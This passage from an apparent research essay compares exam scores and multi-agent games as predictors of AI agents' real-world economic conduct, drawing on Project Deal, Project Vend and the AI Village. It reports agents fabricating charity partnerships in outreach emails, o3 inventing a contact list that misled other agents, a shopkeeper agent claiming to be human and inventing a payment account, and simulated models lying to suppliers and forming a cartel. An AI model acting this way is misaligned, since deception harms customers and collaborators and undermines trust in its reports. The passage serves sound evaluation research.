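Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a better criterion because the researchers could assign models at random and compare prices for the same goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got a Claude agent with a $100 budget, and the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals over Slack without consulting anyone.

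Four copies of the market ran at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of being Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People exchanged the goods from only one market, an all-Opus one in which agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between Opus and Haiku therefore rests on deals that the agents agreed to but people never carried out.

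Opus got better terms on both sides of a sale:

- As a seller, it got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku did. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of about $0.30 to $5.10.
- As a buyer, it paid $2.45 less ($0.50 to $4.40).
- People with Opus completed about two more deals each.

The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that the averages could overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

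Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus. A statistically clear preference would have required at least 20, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate one.

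A general capability ranking would predict this result for two models so far apart. The result doesn't show whether a ranking would work for models close in capability, and a comparison of only two models can't show whether an exam or a game predicts behaviour better. But a different kind of game could have misled someone choosing between the two. Opus 4.5 cooperated more often than Haiku 4.5 in Affonso's dilemma games, which might have suggested that Opus would be a softer bargainer.

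### A shop with real customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. The project compares successive versions of one business rather than rival models. The first version, run by Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. The model turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had invented. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person, and it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering orders.

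The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic also added better tools, new instructions and a second agent as chief executive, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. One of the most effective changes was a rule that the shopkeeper had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The chief executive helped less, because although discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them.

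The agents still behaved oddly even as their results improved. The two agents were ready to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also mistook a vote on the chief executive agent's name for an election to the job, and announced that an employee had won. The agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

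An exam score would have given little warning of this. A model may be able to explain the onion law when asked but fail to apply it when a customer proposes a deal. Andon Labs built Vending-Bench before the shop opened, and Anthropic presents the project as a check on how that simulation carries over to the real world. Anthropic says simulations "only get you so far", but doesn't say which of the shop's failures had already appeared in Vending-Bench.

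The real shopkeeper was too generous, while later Claude models in Vending-Bench this year lied to suppliers, denied refunds and formed a cartel. Anthropic suspects that training its models to be helpful made them act like a friend instead of a business. The difference could also come from the newer models, from customers who enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, or from a simulation that scores only the final balance. Running the same model in both the shop and the simulation would help separate these explanations.

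### Sixteen goals in a shared village

In the AI Village, models work towards open-ended goals with real computers, email accounts and a group chat. From April to December 2025, the organisers set 19 models 16 goals, each lasting 20 to 80 hours, such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* compares models that worked on the same goals. Claude models led on nearly all of these goals. In the merchandise contest, for example, Claude Opus 4 made a $126 profit, while its competitors made about $40.

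Agents that succeeded were not always honest. While promoting a poverty project and a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims, such as partnerships with charities that didn't exist. Only dozens reached anyone, because the agents sent the rest to addresses that didn't exist. The organisers searched 109,000 summaries of the models' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so. That rate is low, but the search would have missed the many false claims that agents made without stating their intention.

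Good teamwork in a short game can carry over poorly to a shared project, as it did for OpenAI's o3. In the maze experiments of Davidson and colleagues, o3 was an excellent partner and shared its full map at the start. In the Village, it invented a contact list of 93 people and convinced the other agents that the list existed, which wasted more than eight hours. The organisers eventually removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information. A partner in a maze can check claims against its own map, but the Village agents accepted the list without seeing it.

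Game results can also depend on outside software when a model has a whole computer. In the Village's chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, instead of choosing their own moves. A chess rating from a closed tournament would measure how well a model plays, but not whether it would look for outside help.

The Village had only one copy of each model, and each copy's memory carried over from goal to goal. Tekofsky therefore treats these events as proof that such conduct can happen, not as a measure of how often it does. The simulated towns came later, so no one could have used them to anticipate these events.

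### Testing both predictors on one outcome

No known study compares a static test and a multi-agent game as predictors of the same real outcome for the same models. Jiang and colleagues report exam scores and trading returns but no game results, and Project Deal used a real market but included only two models.

Combining results from separate studies is risky. Four models played in both Prediction Arena and Google's Game Arena. Their final order on Kalshi was GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, the same as in poker. But Game Arena has three games, and the order in at least one of them would match the Kalshi order by chance about one time in eight. Over the last 23 days on Kalshi, five of the six pairs of models were in the opposite order.

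A proper comparison could extend Project Deal:

1. Choose models from several developers, and record their exam scores and their ratings in a bargaining game before the market opens, with the same harness and reasoning settings throughout.
2. Assign the models at random to people with real goods to trade, and run parallel markets so that different models handle the same items.
3. Measure skill by the prices each model gets, and conduct by the share of its checkable statements that are false and the share of its promises that it breaks.
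4. Split the markets into two halves and compare the rankings, to see how reliable the outcome is.
5. Test which score predicts each outcome better, and whether the game adds anything once the exam score is held fixed.

The main obstacle is the number of models a study would need. If exam scores correlate with prices at 0.4, game ratings correlate with prices at 0.6, and the scores and ratings correlate with each other at 0.7, a study would need about 86 models for an 80% chance of detecting that game ratings are the better predictor.

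A study would need fewer models if it concentrated on cases where the exam and the game disagree. Researchers could pick ten pairs of models that tie on the exam but are clearly apart in the game, such as GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, using each model only once. If the model that ranked higher in the game got better prices in nine of the ten pairs, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, only about 2% of the time. Ten pairs that tie in the game but differ on the exam would test the exam in the same way. Each pair would need many deals, though. Project Deal used 782 deals to measure a gap of about $2.50 between two models of very different strength.
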